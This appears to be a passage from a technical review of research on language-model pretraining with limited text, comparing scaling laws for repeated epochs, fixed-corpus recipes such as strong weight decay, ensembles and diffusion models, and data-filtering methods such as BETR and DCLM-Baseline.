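Across the main set of runs, a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs lost value at a rate that depended on how long the model trained. For runs of eight epochs, the average η was zero or below at 5 training tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 at 300. Chai and Xiong summarise the pattern by the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

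2.7·(D/N)^0.24

Here D includes repeated tokens. The half-value point came at four to five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter (D/N), and at about ten epochs in runs with 300. Model size made almost no difference when D/N was fixed. So η rises with tokens per parameter in these experiments but falls in Qin and colleagues' law.

### Eight epochs in fresh tokens

Suppose we train a model with 500 million parameters on eight passes through a corpus of 10 billion unique tokens. The model processes 80 billion tokens, which takes 2.4×10²⁰ FLOP.

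With a constant R* of 15.4, the effective data is

10 + 10 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−7/15.4)) ≈ 66 billion tokens

In the law with a variable ceiling, the corpus has 20 unique tokens per parameter, so R* = e^10.93 × 20^(−0.42) × (5×10⁸)^(−0.41) ≈ 4.3. The effective data is then

10 + 10 × 4.3 × (1 − e^(−7/4.3)) ≈ 45 billion tokens

The 70 billion repeated tokens are thus worth 56 billion fresh ones under the first law and 35 billion under the second. The laws differ even more on the eighth and last epoch, which is worth 66% of a fresh epoch under the first law and 22% under the second.

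The comparison can also include the other two studies. For the overfitting penalty, the equivalent is the amount of fresh text that would give the same predicted loss. Chai and Xiong's rule gives only the half-value point, which is about nine epochs for this run, so eight epochs are worth slightly more than half. The last column of the table shows the same comparison for the same model with a corpus of only 1 billion tokens.

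| Source of the estimate | 10 billion tokens, eight epochs | 1 billion tokens, eight epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 66 billion (η = 0.80) | 6.6 billion (η = 0.80) |
| Qin and colleagues | 45 billion (η = 0.49) | 6.2 billion (η = 0.75) |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest law | 68 billion (η = 0.82) | 4.5 billion (η = 0.50) |
| Chai and Xiong, half-value rule | Slightly over 45 billion (η just above 0.5) | Under 4.5 billion (η below 0.5) |

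The 68 billion figure is an extrapolation, since none of the corpora that Lovelace and colleagues repeated held more than 800 million tokens. Still, going from the larger corpus to the smaller one clearly leaves η unchanged in the first row, raises it in the second and lowers it in the other two.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines, and Chai and Xiong separate two. Comparing repeated training with a single epoch on the same text shows whether a developer with no more text should keep training. Comparing it with training on fresh text at the same compute shows how much the shortage hurts performance. Four epochs can easily beat one epoch and still fall short of training on four times as much fresh text.

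Studies of larger models also differ in what they keep fixed as the model grows. Chai and Xiong tried three designs.

| Kept fixed as the model grows | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | One epoch on the same text | The best number of epochs fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | One epoch on the same text | The best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text |
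| Training tokens per parameter (20), with half drawn from a subset read eight times | Fresh text at the same compute | The extra loss was a third smaller at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million on web text, and a fifth smaller on code |

Larger models appear to tolerate less repetition in the first row and more in the third. Both results follow from R·N/U, the quantity in the overfitting penalty. In the main set of runs, the extra loss compared with fresh text was almost proportional to R·N/U. This quantity rises with the number of parameters when the corpus stays the same size, but barely changes when the corpus grows with the model, falling slightly because the part of the model that stores its vocabulary makes up a smaller share of a larger model.

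This account does not explain why η rises with tokens per parameter in one study and falls in another. Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens in the ratio, but that does not explain the conflict either, because unique and total tokens per parameter are proportional for a given number of epochs. Chai and Xiong point to two differences between the studies.

Qin and colleagues obtained η by solving a fitted scaling law for the value that reproduces each run's loss. Where the loss curve is flat, a tiny error in the loss produces a large error in the estimated number of tokens. For the example model with 59 million parameters, changing the final loss by 0.002 in either direction gives values of η from 0.63 to 1.12. When Chai and Xiong applied the fitted-law method to their own runs, η showed no consistent trend.

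The second is weight decay. Qin and colleagues tuned it, trying values up to 16 times the usual one, while Chai and Xiong used none. Weight decay should help most in runs with few unique tokens per parameter, where overfitting is worst. Raising η in those runs would flatten or reverse the trend. The constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted allow a rough check. With ten times the usual weight decay, eight epochs over the 1-billion-token corpus are worth about 6.1 billion fresh tokens, almost the same as in Qin's law, instead of 4.5 billion. But η for eight epochs over the larger corpus also rises, to about 0.9, so by this law weight decay narrows the gap between the two corpora without reversing it.

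The measured curves are better evidence about the direction, at least for training without strong regularization. They are not conclusive, because most configurations were run only once.

### More epochs or more parameters

A developer with a fixed corpus and spare compute can train for more epochs or train a larger model. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that epochs should grow slightly faster than parameters. To test this, they trained two models with the same compute on the same 25 billion unique tokens. The model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a lower loss than the one with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for 7 epochs.

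Lovelace and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and tested it in the same way, with 500 million unique tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOP. The overfitting law called for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, the effective-data formula for 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the Chinchilla formula for 700 million parameters and ten epochs. The largest model clearly had the lowest loss, at 2.88, compared with 2.96 for the effective-data formula and 3.02 for the Chinchilla formula.

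They trace the conflict to the constants in the earlier study. Muennighoff and colleagues took the basic Chinchilla constants from a fit to the original Chinchilla team's data. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in their own one-epoch runs, while refitted constants explain 99%. The 2023 law also discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the corpus, in the same way as repeated tokens. With the refitted constants, that discount nearly disappears and the recommendation reverses.

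The 6.3-billion-parameter model's better result is consistent with this. The simplest law that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the same published runs also predicts a lower loss for the smaller model, by about 0.004. At that compute budget, 8.7 billion parameters would be slightly too many even with unlimited fresh text.

The two tests also differ widely in compute and in training tokens per parameter. The one with 25 billion tokens used about 50 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass, and its models trained on 20 to 38 tokens per parameter. The winning models in the later tests used 130 to 270 times the single-pass compute and trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's main runs, which start at five tokens per parameter, suggest what happens in between. According to their fit, the best way to use more compute on a fixed corpus is to increase model size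 and the number of epochs together, each roughly with the square root of compute. The predicted loss stops improving at five to six epochs. After that, neither more epochs nor a larger model helps within the range they tested, and they suggest that any further gains would require much larger models with fewer than five training tokens per parameter.

So the evidence favours splitting moderate amounts of extra compute between epochs and parameters, and using very large amounts for parameters. Small mistakes near the optimum raise the loss only slightly. Ignoring the harm from repetition makes models up to a fifth too small, but raises the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte (measured per byte of text instead of per token).

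### What late epochs add to effective compute

The usual formula for training compute, 6ND, counts the eighth reading of a token the same as the first, and so does any measure of progress built on it. In the worked example with 10 billion unique tokens, the run uses 2.4×10²⁰ FLOP. Training the same model on the equivalent number of fresh tokens would take 2.0×10²⁰ FLOP under the constant-ceiling law, or 1.3×10²⁰ under the variable one. The raw count therefore overstates the run's fresh-token compute by about 20% under the first law and 80% under the second.

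The overstatement grows with every epoch. Going from eight epochs to sixteen doubles raw training compute, but effective data rises by only 60% under the first law and 16% under the second.

Replacing D with D′ in the compute formula would fix this if everyone agreed on D′, but no single correction factor would work for all developers, or for one developer over time. The discount varies with corpus size, model size and training settings, and the laws differ even on the direction of some of these effects.

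Very late epochs can also have negative value. Chai and Xiong trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens for different numbers of epochs. Its loss was 1.05 bits per byte after one epoch, 0.96 after four and 1.55 after 32, although the last run used 32 times the compute of the first. No value of η between 0 and 1 can describe this, because even worthless repeats would leave the model as good as it was after one epoch. In the main set, 80 repeated runs can be compared with a one-epoch run on the same amount of unique text, and 21 of them ended with a higher loss. A competent developer would stop before this happens, so such runs matter less for records of real progress than for choosing a formula.

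The same arithmetic shows how much compute fresh text saves. Suppose a model with 500 million parameters can train either on 10 billion tokens, repeated, or on as much fresh text as it needs. Under the constant-ceiling law, matching the result of 100 billion fresh tokens takes about 14.5 epochs on the repeated text, so fresh text has a compute multiplier of 1.45. Matching 160 billion takes about 58 epochs, for a multiplier of 3.6. Above 164 billion, no number of epochs is enough. Under Qin and colleagues' law, that limit is only 53 billion.

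A larger model could make up some of the difference, but how much depends on the disputed discount on extra parameters. With that discount, the 2023 law implies that no combination of epochs and parameters can make a fixed corpus worth more than about 95 times the compute of its best single pass. Without it, the limit is above 10,000 times. Either way, the compute multiplier for new text grows as the target approaches the limit, as it does near the loss floor of a single pass.

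### Limits of the experiments

Most of these models are small. Qin and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most 600 million parameters, and Chai and Xiong's main runs use at most 361 million. The largest repeated runs, from 2023, used models with 8.7 billion parameters and processed fewer than 200 billion tokens. Applying the laws to frontier training means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude in compute, and the variable-ceiling law and the overfitting penalty diverge more the further they are extrapolated.

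The main laws also come from web text repeated in full, with the repeats spread across epochs. Chai and Xiong found that each of these conditions matters. Repeating each section of the corpus many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats across epochs. After 16 epochs, a model trained on code from GitHub had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. Developers usually repeat some sources more than others, and the law for whole-corpus repetition overstated the damage about fourfold when only part of the training text was repeated.

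All four laws predict loss, and there is less evidence about performance on tasks. Qin and colleagues found that models trained on repeated text and models trained on paraphrased text followed the same curve relating loss to benchmark results. In Lovelace and colleagues' tests of which model to train, the configurations with the lowest loss also had the best average score across 19 tasks. But models this small do little better than chance on hard questions, so both teams scored them partly or wholly by the probability they assigned to the correct answer. That probability can rise long before a model starts answering correctly.

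## Experiments with a fixed corpus and unlimited compute

Most experiments on repetition used settings that developers had chosen for training on fresh text, which a model has little chance to memorise. Newer experiments change those settings. Researchers fix the amount of unique text, use as much compute as they can, and look for the recipe that produces the best model. Like a better corpus, such a recipe may have no finite compute multiplier.

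### Comparing recipes by their limits

Kim and colleagues compare recipes by their *asymptote*, the loss that a recipe approaches as compute grows without limit, rather than by the usual method of giving each recipe the same compute. They train models at several scales, fit a curve that levels off, and use that level as their estimate of the asymptote. By this standard, a recipe that does worse at small compute budgets can still be the better one.

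The experiments started with 200 million tokens of filtered web text. The standard recipe is to repeat the text and enlarge the model, but both steps led to overfitting. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with this recipe was 3.75.

The first remedy was stronger weight decay. With a stronger pull towards zero, a parameter stays large only if many examples keep increasing it, so the model retains patterns that recur across the corpus and loses details from single documents. The usual setting is 0.1. Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each update), and their two largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Loss then fell steadily as the model grew, following

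3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. By this formula the largest model is within 0.04 of the limit, so the estimate of 3.43 needs little extrapolation.

The second remedy was an *ensemble*, a group of models that are trained separately from different random starting parameters and whose predictions are averaged. Averaging cancels some of the errors particular to each model. With K models, the ensemble's remaining gap to its limit as K grows shrank roughly as 1/K, as it would for independent random errors. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

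The best settings for a single model were wrong for a member of a large ensemble. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Such members overfit more, but they may learn different things from the same text, which would make averaging them more useful. Increasing both the number and the size of the members gave the lowest estimate, 3.17.

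To convert these gains into an equivalent amount of text, the team also trained models with the standard recipe on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens. The resulting curve shows how much unique text that recipe would need to reach each limit.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Lowest or limiting loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: more epochs, larger model | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one ever larger model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
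| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 | About 3.0 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 | About 3.7 |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The two approximate values are calculated from the constants Kim and colleagues report for their curves. The models they actually trained had smaller multipliers, 2.09 for the best single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

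An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as a single member. To avoid this, the team had such an ensemble generate text and trained one new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of real and generated text. This student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Even a single teacher of the student's size brought the loss down to about 3.43, and neither experiment used an outside model.

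The team also tried the approach on mathematics, starting from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. An ensemble of eight models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a data multiplier of 17.5, which is probably too high because the run on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings. Using smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so with better settings the model trained on the larger corpus might have scored higher than the ensemble.

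### Limits that move with the settings

Batch size also matters when training from scratch. Kim and colleagues had chosen theirs in a single-pass test. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned it for repeated data, training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens. Reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the largest model's loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised its best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Small batches make each update noisier, which probably makes memorisation harder. Cutting the documents into new sequences every epoch and applying weight decay to the model's vocabulary tables lowered the loss further, to 2.946 after 32 epochs.

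With the small batch, the best weight decay was only 0.3. The factor of 30 is therefore specific to one setup, and the estimated limit of 3.43 applies to one group of settings. Other settings may produce a better model from the same text.

Steady improvement with scale also depends on how the models are trained. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) used 100 million unique tokens to test the older practice of training a single model with the same weight decay and learning rate at every scale. The loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and rose with larger budgets. They then fitted rules that raise weight decay for larger models and more epochs and lower it for larger corpora. With these rules and ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and less than 3.20 at 10²⁰. With the rules alone, the loss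 eventually rose again even though the fitted law predicted further improvement, so a smooth curve through smaller models is weak evidence about the limit for much larger ones.

Xu and colleagues looked for gains beyond those from strong weight decay. At each step their model predicts the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden. This reduced the loss at every size they tried, by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that the method helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The second prediction needs an extra pass through the model, so each step takes more compute.

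Their runs also show that going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss more for larger models. The Chinchilla formula predicts the same reduction for every model, because it adds separate penalties for model size and data. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a law in which the two penalties interact, and it fits both their runs and those of Kim and colleagues better. This means the loss floors calculated earlier from the Chinchilla formula are rough estimates when a model trains for many epochs.

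### Text-diffusion models on repeated data

A *text-diffusion model* learns to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a fully hidden passage and fills it in over several steps.

Earlier comparisons found that, on fresh text, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as next-token models to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared the two on repeated text. They trained 100 models of each type on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The diffusion models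 showed no sign of overfitting. In the effective-data formula for repeated text, R* was about 500 for diffusion and about 30 for next-token prediction.

Prabhudesai and colleagues used fitted scaling laws to calculate the compute at which diffusion catches up. It grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens it is about 4.7×10¹⁹ FLOP, and ten times as much text raises this threshold about 150-fold.

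They attribute the advantage to practice at predicting tokens in many different orders. In support of this, next-token models that also trained on shuffled sequences came closer to the performance of diffusion models as the number of orderings rose to 16. Hiding tokens from ordinary next-token models did not help in their tests.

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They trained models with about 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. For one model, they kept the next-token objective but hid a random share of the input tokens, as in diffusion training, and drew a new share for each sequence.

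| Training method | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, usual settings | 46.8% |
| Next-token prediction with randomly hidden input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Next-token prediction, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token prediction, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

*Dropout* switches off a random part of the network at each step, so the model cannot rely on any one part. Hiding tokens reproduced almost all the benefit of diffusion, and two older remedies for overfitting did better. Nobody has explained why hiding tokens worked here but not for Prabhudesai and colleagues. The two teams implemented it differently, and Gao and colleagues had at least 30 times as much text.

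The evidence on weight decay is more consistent. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both diffusion and next-token prediction. Xu and colleagues reproduced the diffusion advantage at that setting in models with 257 million parameters, with losses of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction. Most of the original gap came from a next-token baseline that overfitted more than it needed to. These results do not prove that next-token prediction is better, because the figure for diffusion is an upper bound on its true loss.

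### The cost in compute

Ensembles and diffusion need extra compute, unlike stronger weight decay, and they waste it when the compute budget is small. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a budget of four epochs over 100 million tokens. One model trained for all four epochs reached a loss of 3.365, while an ensemble of four models trained for one epoch each reached only 3.687. A single model had a loss of 3.802 after one epoch, so by interpolation it would need between 1.4 and 1.8 epochs to match the ensemble, which used four in total. The ensemble's compute multiplier is therefore about 0.4.

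At large budgets the multiplier is undefined, because the older recipe cannot match the newer one's loss with any amount of compute. The recipe from Baron and colleagues reaches a loss of 3.27 with 10¹⁹ FLOP, whereas the older one never gets below 3.35. The multiplier for diffusion also becomes undefined when the baseline has ordinary weight decay. It is as low as 1/16 with fresh text, rises to 1 at the crossover, and is undefined at a loss of 3.55. Raising the baseline's weight decay may make it finite again, so the multiplier depends as much on how weak the baseline is as on how well diffusion performs.

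These methods are worthwhile only when compute is very large relative to the amount of text. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a second ensemble member is worthwhile above 1.4×10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the corpus. For 100 million tokens that is 2.2×10¹⁹ FLOP, about 7,000 times the compute of a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter. Yu and Xiong forecast that the next generation of frontier models will have a tenth of the text that a compute-optimal run needs, which corresponds to only 100 times the single-pass compute. If the rule holds at that scale, which is a long extrapolation, separately trained ensembles would still be a poor use of compute.

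Ensembles that take less compute to train may become worthwhile much sooner. Mandal and colleagues saved several copies of one model near the end of its training and averaged their predictions. This lowered the loss from 3.365 to 3.326 within the same four epochs. The method adds almost no training compute, although using the ensemble still requires running every copy.

A count of FLOP also leaves out training time. Each update must finish before the next can begin, so training with small batches is slow however many chips are available. Min extrapolates to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, which would need about 214 epochs. Training it would take 9×10²⁶ FLOP and more than 22 years on about 6,100 chips. Min calls the example illustrative because it is far beyond the scale of the experiments. In a measured case with a fixed deadline, a run with small batches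 on 16 chips used less compute but reached a lower loss than a run with large batches on 64 chips. The lower loss came from the smaller batches, a benefit that a count of FLOP does not show.

### Counting in tokens

The data multiplier avoids the worst of these problems, since it stays finite where the compute multiplier does not. It also measures better text and better use of text in the same unit. A filter that makes each token worth two and a training method that extracts twice as much from each token both have a data multiplier of 2.

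However, the data multiplier depends on how much compute the new recipe uses. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest loss wins. Separate tracks allow different amounts of time on a machine with eight H100 chips, and one track is almost unlimited. Mandal and colleagues, most of whom work at Q Labs, convert losses from this setting into data multipliers. They use a reference curve from nanochat, a public training recipe, run on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The same conversion gives these results for the contest records from early May 2026.

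| Track | Record loss | Chip-hours used | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.332 | 2 | 4.4 |
| One hour | 3.195 | 8 | 6.1 |
| Two hours | 3.144 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1 |

The unlimited record used about 1,100 times as many chip-hours as the shortest track, but its data multiplier is less than three times as large. A figure such as "12 times the data" should therefore be reported with the compute used, just as a compute multiplier should be reported with the size of the run.

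The size of the gain also depends on the baseline here. Mandal and colleagues reached a loss of 2.987 with 960 epochs spread over five training runs, for a multiplier of 12.9. They saved a copy of the model every two epochs, trained each copy partly to imitate the one before it, and combined the copies with fitted weights. But a single model of the same kind, trained normally for four epochs, has a multiplier of 4.0 on the nanochat curve. Relative to that model, the additional techniques raise the multiplier by a factor of about three.

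Benchmarks give a multiplier of 16 for the same ensemble, but they measure it poorly at this scale. On the reference curve, doubling the text from 1 billion to 2 billion tokens raises the average score by only three percentage points, so an error of one point changes the multiplier by about three. The standard error on each benchmark is at least one point.

All these corpora are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use. Kim and colleagues argue that their multiplier will persist as the corpus grows, because the curves for their three recipes have similar exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and level off at similar losses (1.89 to 1.96). If the exponents and limits were identical, the multiplier would be the same at every corpus size. But the curves are based on four corpora of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and small differences become large over a long extrapolation. If two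 curves had the same limit but one exponent was 0.23 and the other 0.24, the multiplier at 10 trillion tokens would be 3.3 or 8.3 instead of 5.17, depending on which recipe had the larger exponent. A difference in the limits would matter even more, because at that size the standard recipe's loss would be only about 0.15 above its limit, and the estimated limits differ by up to 0.07.

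## Experiments on filtering at different compute budgets

Developers who cannot get more text can still choose which text to train on, which for web pages mostly means deciding what to throw away. When text is limited, a filter's compute multiplier should change with the size of the training run, according to the scaling-law equations. Several teams have tested this by comparing strict and loose filters at many compute budgets. In most of these experiments, the best filter becomes looser as compute grows.

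### From web crawl to training corpus

A typical pipeline starts with simple rules, such as discarding non-English pages. It then removes copies and near-copies of the same document. Finally, a classifier scores the remaining documents, and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring ones. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text each one kept.

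| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| No pages with too much repeated text | 45.3% |
| Only pages that contain common English words such as "the" at least twice | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (these rules and others like them) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a classifier) | 2.1% |

The classifier in DCLM-Baseline is a FastText model, which scores a document by the words and short phrases in it. Its developers trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from good examples, which were explanations from a Reddit forum and synthetic instructions with answers. The whole pipeline reduces a crawl of 240 trillion tokens to about 3.8 trillion.

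Even that figure overstates the amount of distinct text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. DCLM-Baseline's developers had removed duplicates only within separate portions of the crawl, so versions built from more portions kept more copies. Small experiments on random samples of such a corpus therefore involve fewer repeats than a full-scale run would.

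### Measuring a filter's multiplier

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) introduced *benchmark-targeted ranking* (BETR), a filter that selects text resembling benchmark questions. Most filters instead select text that researchers consider good. BETR works in three steps.

- The researchers take 10 million documents from the pool and the training questions of ten benchmarks. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
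- They rank the documents by their similarity to each question. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so it needs to be relevant to only one of them.
- They train a FastText classifier to recognise the top tenth of these documents, run it on the whole pool, and by default keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

To measure the gain, the team trained 53 models on each of 11 corpora. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and each took roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP to train. To compare the models on the same text, the team measured each one's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They then fitted a Chinchilla-style formula to the results for each corpus, and a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

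The result is a curve of accuracy against compute for each corpus. The shift between two curves gives the compute multiplier at each accuracy, and the published multipliers are averages over all the accuracies that both curves reach.

Such an average hides any change with scale, and filtering can change the slope of the loss curve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a similar comparison for filters that remove text about a subject the model should not learn. On that subject, loss fell more slowly with compute after filtering, so the gap between the filtered and unfiltered recipes grew with scale.

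### BETR from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP

The Apple team tested BETR on two pools of web text. DCLM-RefinedWeb holds 24 trillion tokens, with many near-duplicates. Nemotron-CC holds 6.3 trillion, including 1.9 trillion that a model generated by rephrasing web pages.

| BETR compared with | DCLM-RefinedWeb | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 4.7× | 4.7× |
| The DCLM-Baseline classifier | 1.8× | 2.5× |
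| Nemotron-CC's own high-quality subset | Not applicable | 2.8× |

The overall multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline combines the 1.8 and the 2.5. The figure of 4.7 "over unfiltered data" measures only the value of the last filtering step, because both pools had already been filtered with rules like those in the first table.

The team also varied the share of Nemotron-CC that the filter kept, testing 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. Keeping 3% worked best below about 10²¹ FLOP, and keeping 10% worked best around 10²² FLOP. The fitted curves predict that 30% becomes the best of the four at 10²³ FLOP, which is beyond the largest of these runs. As a formula, the best percentage to keep is

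F = 4×10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

This gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOP and 22% at 10²³. On DCLM-RefinedWeb the exponent is only 0.14, and the best percentage at 10²³ FLOP is about 10%. The difference may come from the pools, since rephrasing and more thorough deduplication could make the lower-ranked part of Nemotron-CC more worth keeping.

The filter becomes looser because larger models benefit more from varied, lower-ranked text. Repetition cannot explain this trend, because these runs used each token at most once and the analysis assumes unlimited text. When the team kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and trained it for longer, the best percentage grew as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. In compute-optimal training, parameters and tokens each grow roughly as C^0.5. If their effects on the best percentage multiply, the exponent on model size must be about 0.37, almost three times the exponent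 on tokens. A developer who trains a small model on a very large number of tokens should therefore filter more strictly than one who spends the same compute on a larger model.

The multiplier for any one filter also changes with the compute budget. The published constants allow a rough calculation for the version that keeps 30% of Nemotron-CC, at 11 training tokens per parameter. Measured by loss on correct answers, its multiplier over the whole pool falls from about 4.3 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 3.1 at 10²¹ FLOP on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but rises from about 2.4 to 3.7 on MMLU over the same range. The constants have wide error ranges, so the opposite trends matter more than the exact values.

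BETR's lead in accuracy was smaller in larger runs. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, its average accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of the whole DCLM-RefinedWeb pool. With 1.4 trillion tokens the lead was 3.2 points, and on Nemotron-CC it fell from 5.1 to 2.6. Accuracy rises more slowly for every corpus at this level. By interpolation between the DCLM-RefinedWeb runs, the whole pool needs roughly six or seven times as many tokens as the filtered text to reach an accuracy of 62% or 63%. The lead would also halve if the multiplier stayed constant at that size, so these four runs do not show whether the multiplier shrank.

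The choice of tests affects the multiplier more than the choice of scale does. The same models were also evaluated on 39 other benchmarks that this version of BETR had not targeted. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR averaged 44.2, the same as the whole pool, while DCLM-Baseline averaged 46.3. BETR's multiplier was therefore about 1 on these benchmarks, compared with 4.7 on the other set of tests.

When the team instead targeted the 39 benchmarks, the model scored 46.4 on them and still slightly outperformed DCLM-Baseline on the original ten, 65.0 to 64.8. Targeting one benchmark at a time produced models that specialized in that benchmark. For example, a model trained on text resembling HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, had the best HellaSwag score, but it averaged 54.1 across the ten benchmarks, below the 56.0 from training on the whole pool.

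### Filters that run out of text

When the pool is limited, a strict filter also forces the model to train repeatedly on the data that remains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, call this the quality–quantity trade-off. They demonstrated it with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. They modeled their filter on that of the public dataset LAION and kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched the images.

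With a budget of 128 million training samples, training on the filtered pairs gave an average accuracy over 18 tasks 7.5 points higher than training on the whole pool. The lead shrank with more training, and beyond about 450 million samples the whole pool was better. By then each filtered pair had been used more than 30 times, but each pair in the whole pool only three or four times.

To model this, Goyal and colleagues start with a curve for how the error falls with the number of samples seen, n:

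error = a·n^b + d

The exponent b is negative, and better data has a b further from zero. When a sample repeats, b shrinks towards zero with a half-life τ. At reading number k + 1 it is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

With a half-life of five epochs, for example, b shrinks from −0.18 to −0.09 by the sixth reading. This formula makes the error fall more slowly, whereas the effective-data formula for repeated text reduces the number of tokens that count.

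The best tenth of the pool had a b of about −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had about −0.10. After around four epochs, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best. Goyal and colleagues used the curves for each tenth to predict results for combinations. They predicted that the best choice for ImageNet accuracy was to keep the top 10% of the pool for budgets up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

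These budgets apply to a pool of 128 million pairs. CLIP training compares each image with many captions, so the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of pairs. The team notes that with a larger pool, the filtered pairs might be repeated more times before training on the whole pool gives better results.

### Ten epochs of filtered text

Fang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about strict filters for language models. They compared DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb, a dataset ten times larger that contains it. Training for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline beat training for one epoch on RefinedWeb, with the same total number of tokens. The result held across several orders of magnitude in compute, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, or about 1.9×10²² FLOP.

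The result depended on stronger weight decay. The table gives the scores of the 12.6-billion-parameter models, a normalised average over 22 tasks.

| Epochs of DCLM-Baseline | Usual weight decay | Twice the usual | Three times the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the usual weight decay, training for ten epochs instead of one worsens the result by 0.061. Doubling the weight decay eliminates more than half of that difference. A team that kept the weight decay used for single-epoch training would conclude that filtered text stops being useful much sooner than it does.

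In both studies, filtering gave better results at ten passes through the filtered data. The CLIP experiment reached ten passes at 128 million samples, where the filter led by 7.5 points. The whole pool did better once training made more than 30 passes through the filtered pairs, but Fang and colleagues did not test that many. They also made only one pass through RefinedWeb, whereas the CLIP experiment made several through the whole pool. They expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes through RefinedWeb would beat heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline.

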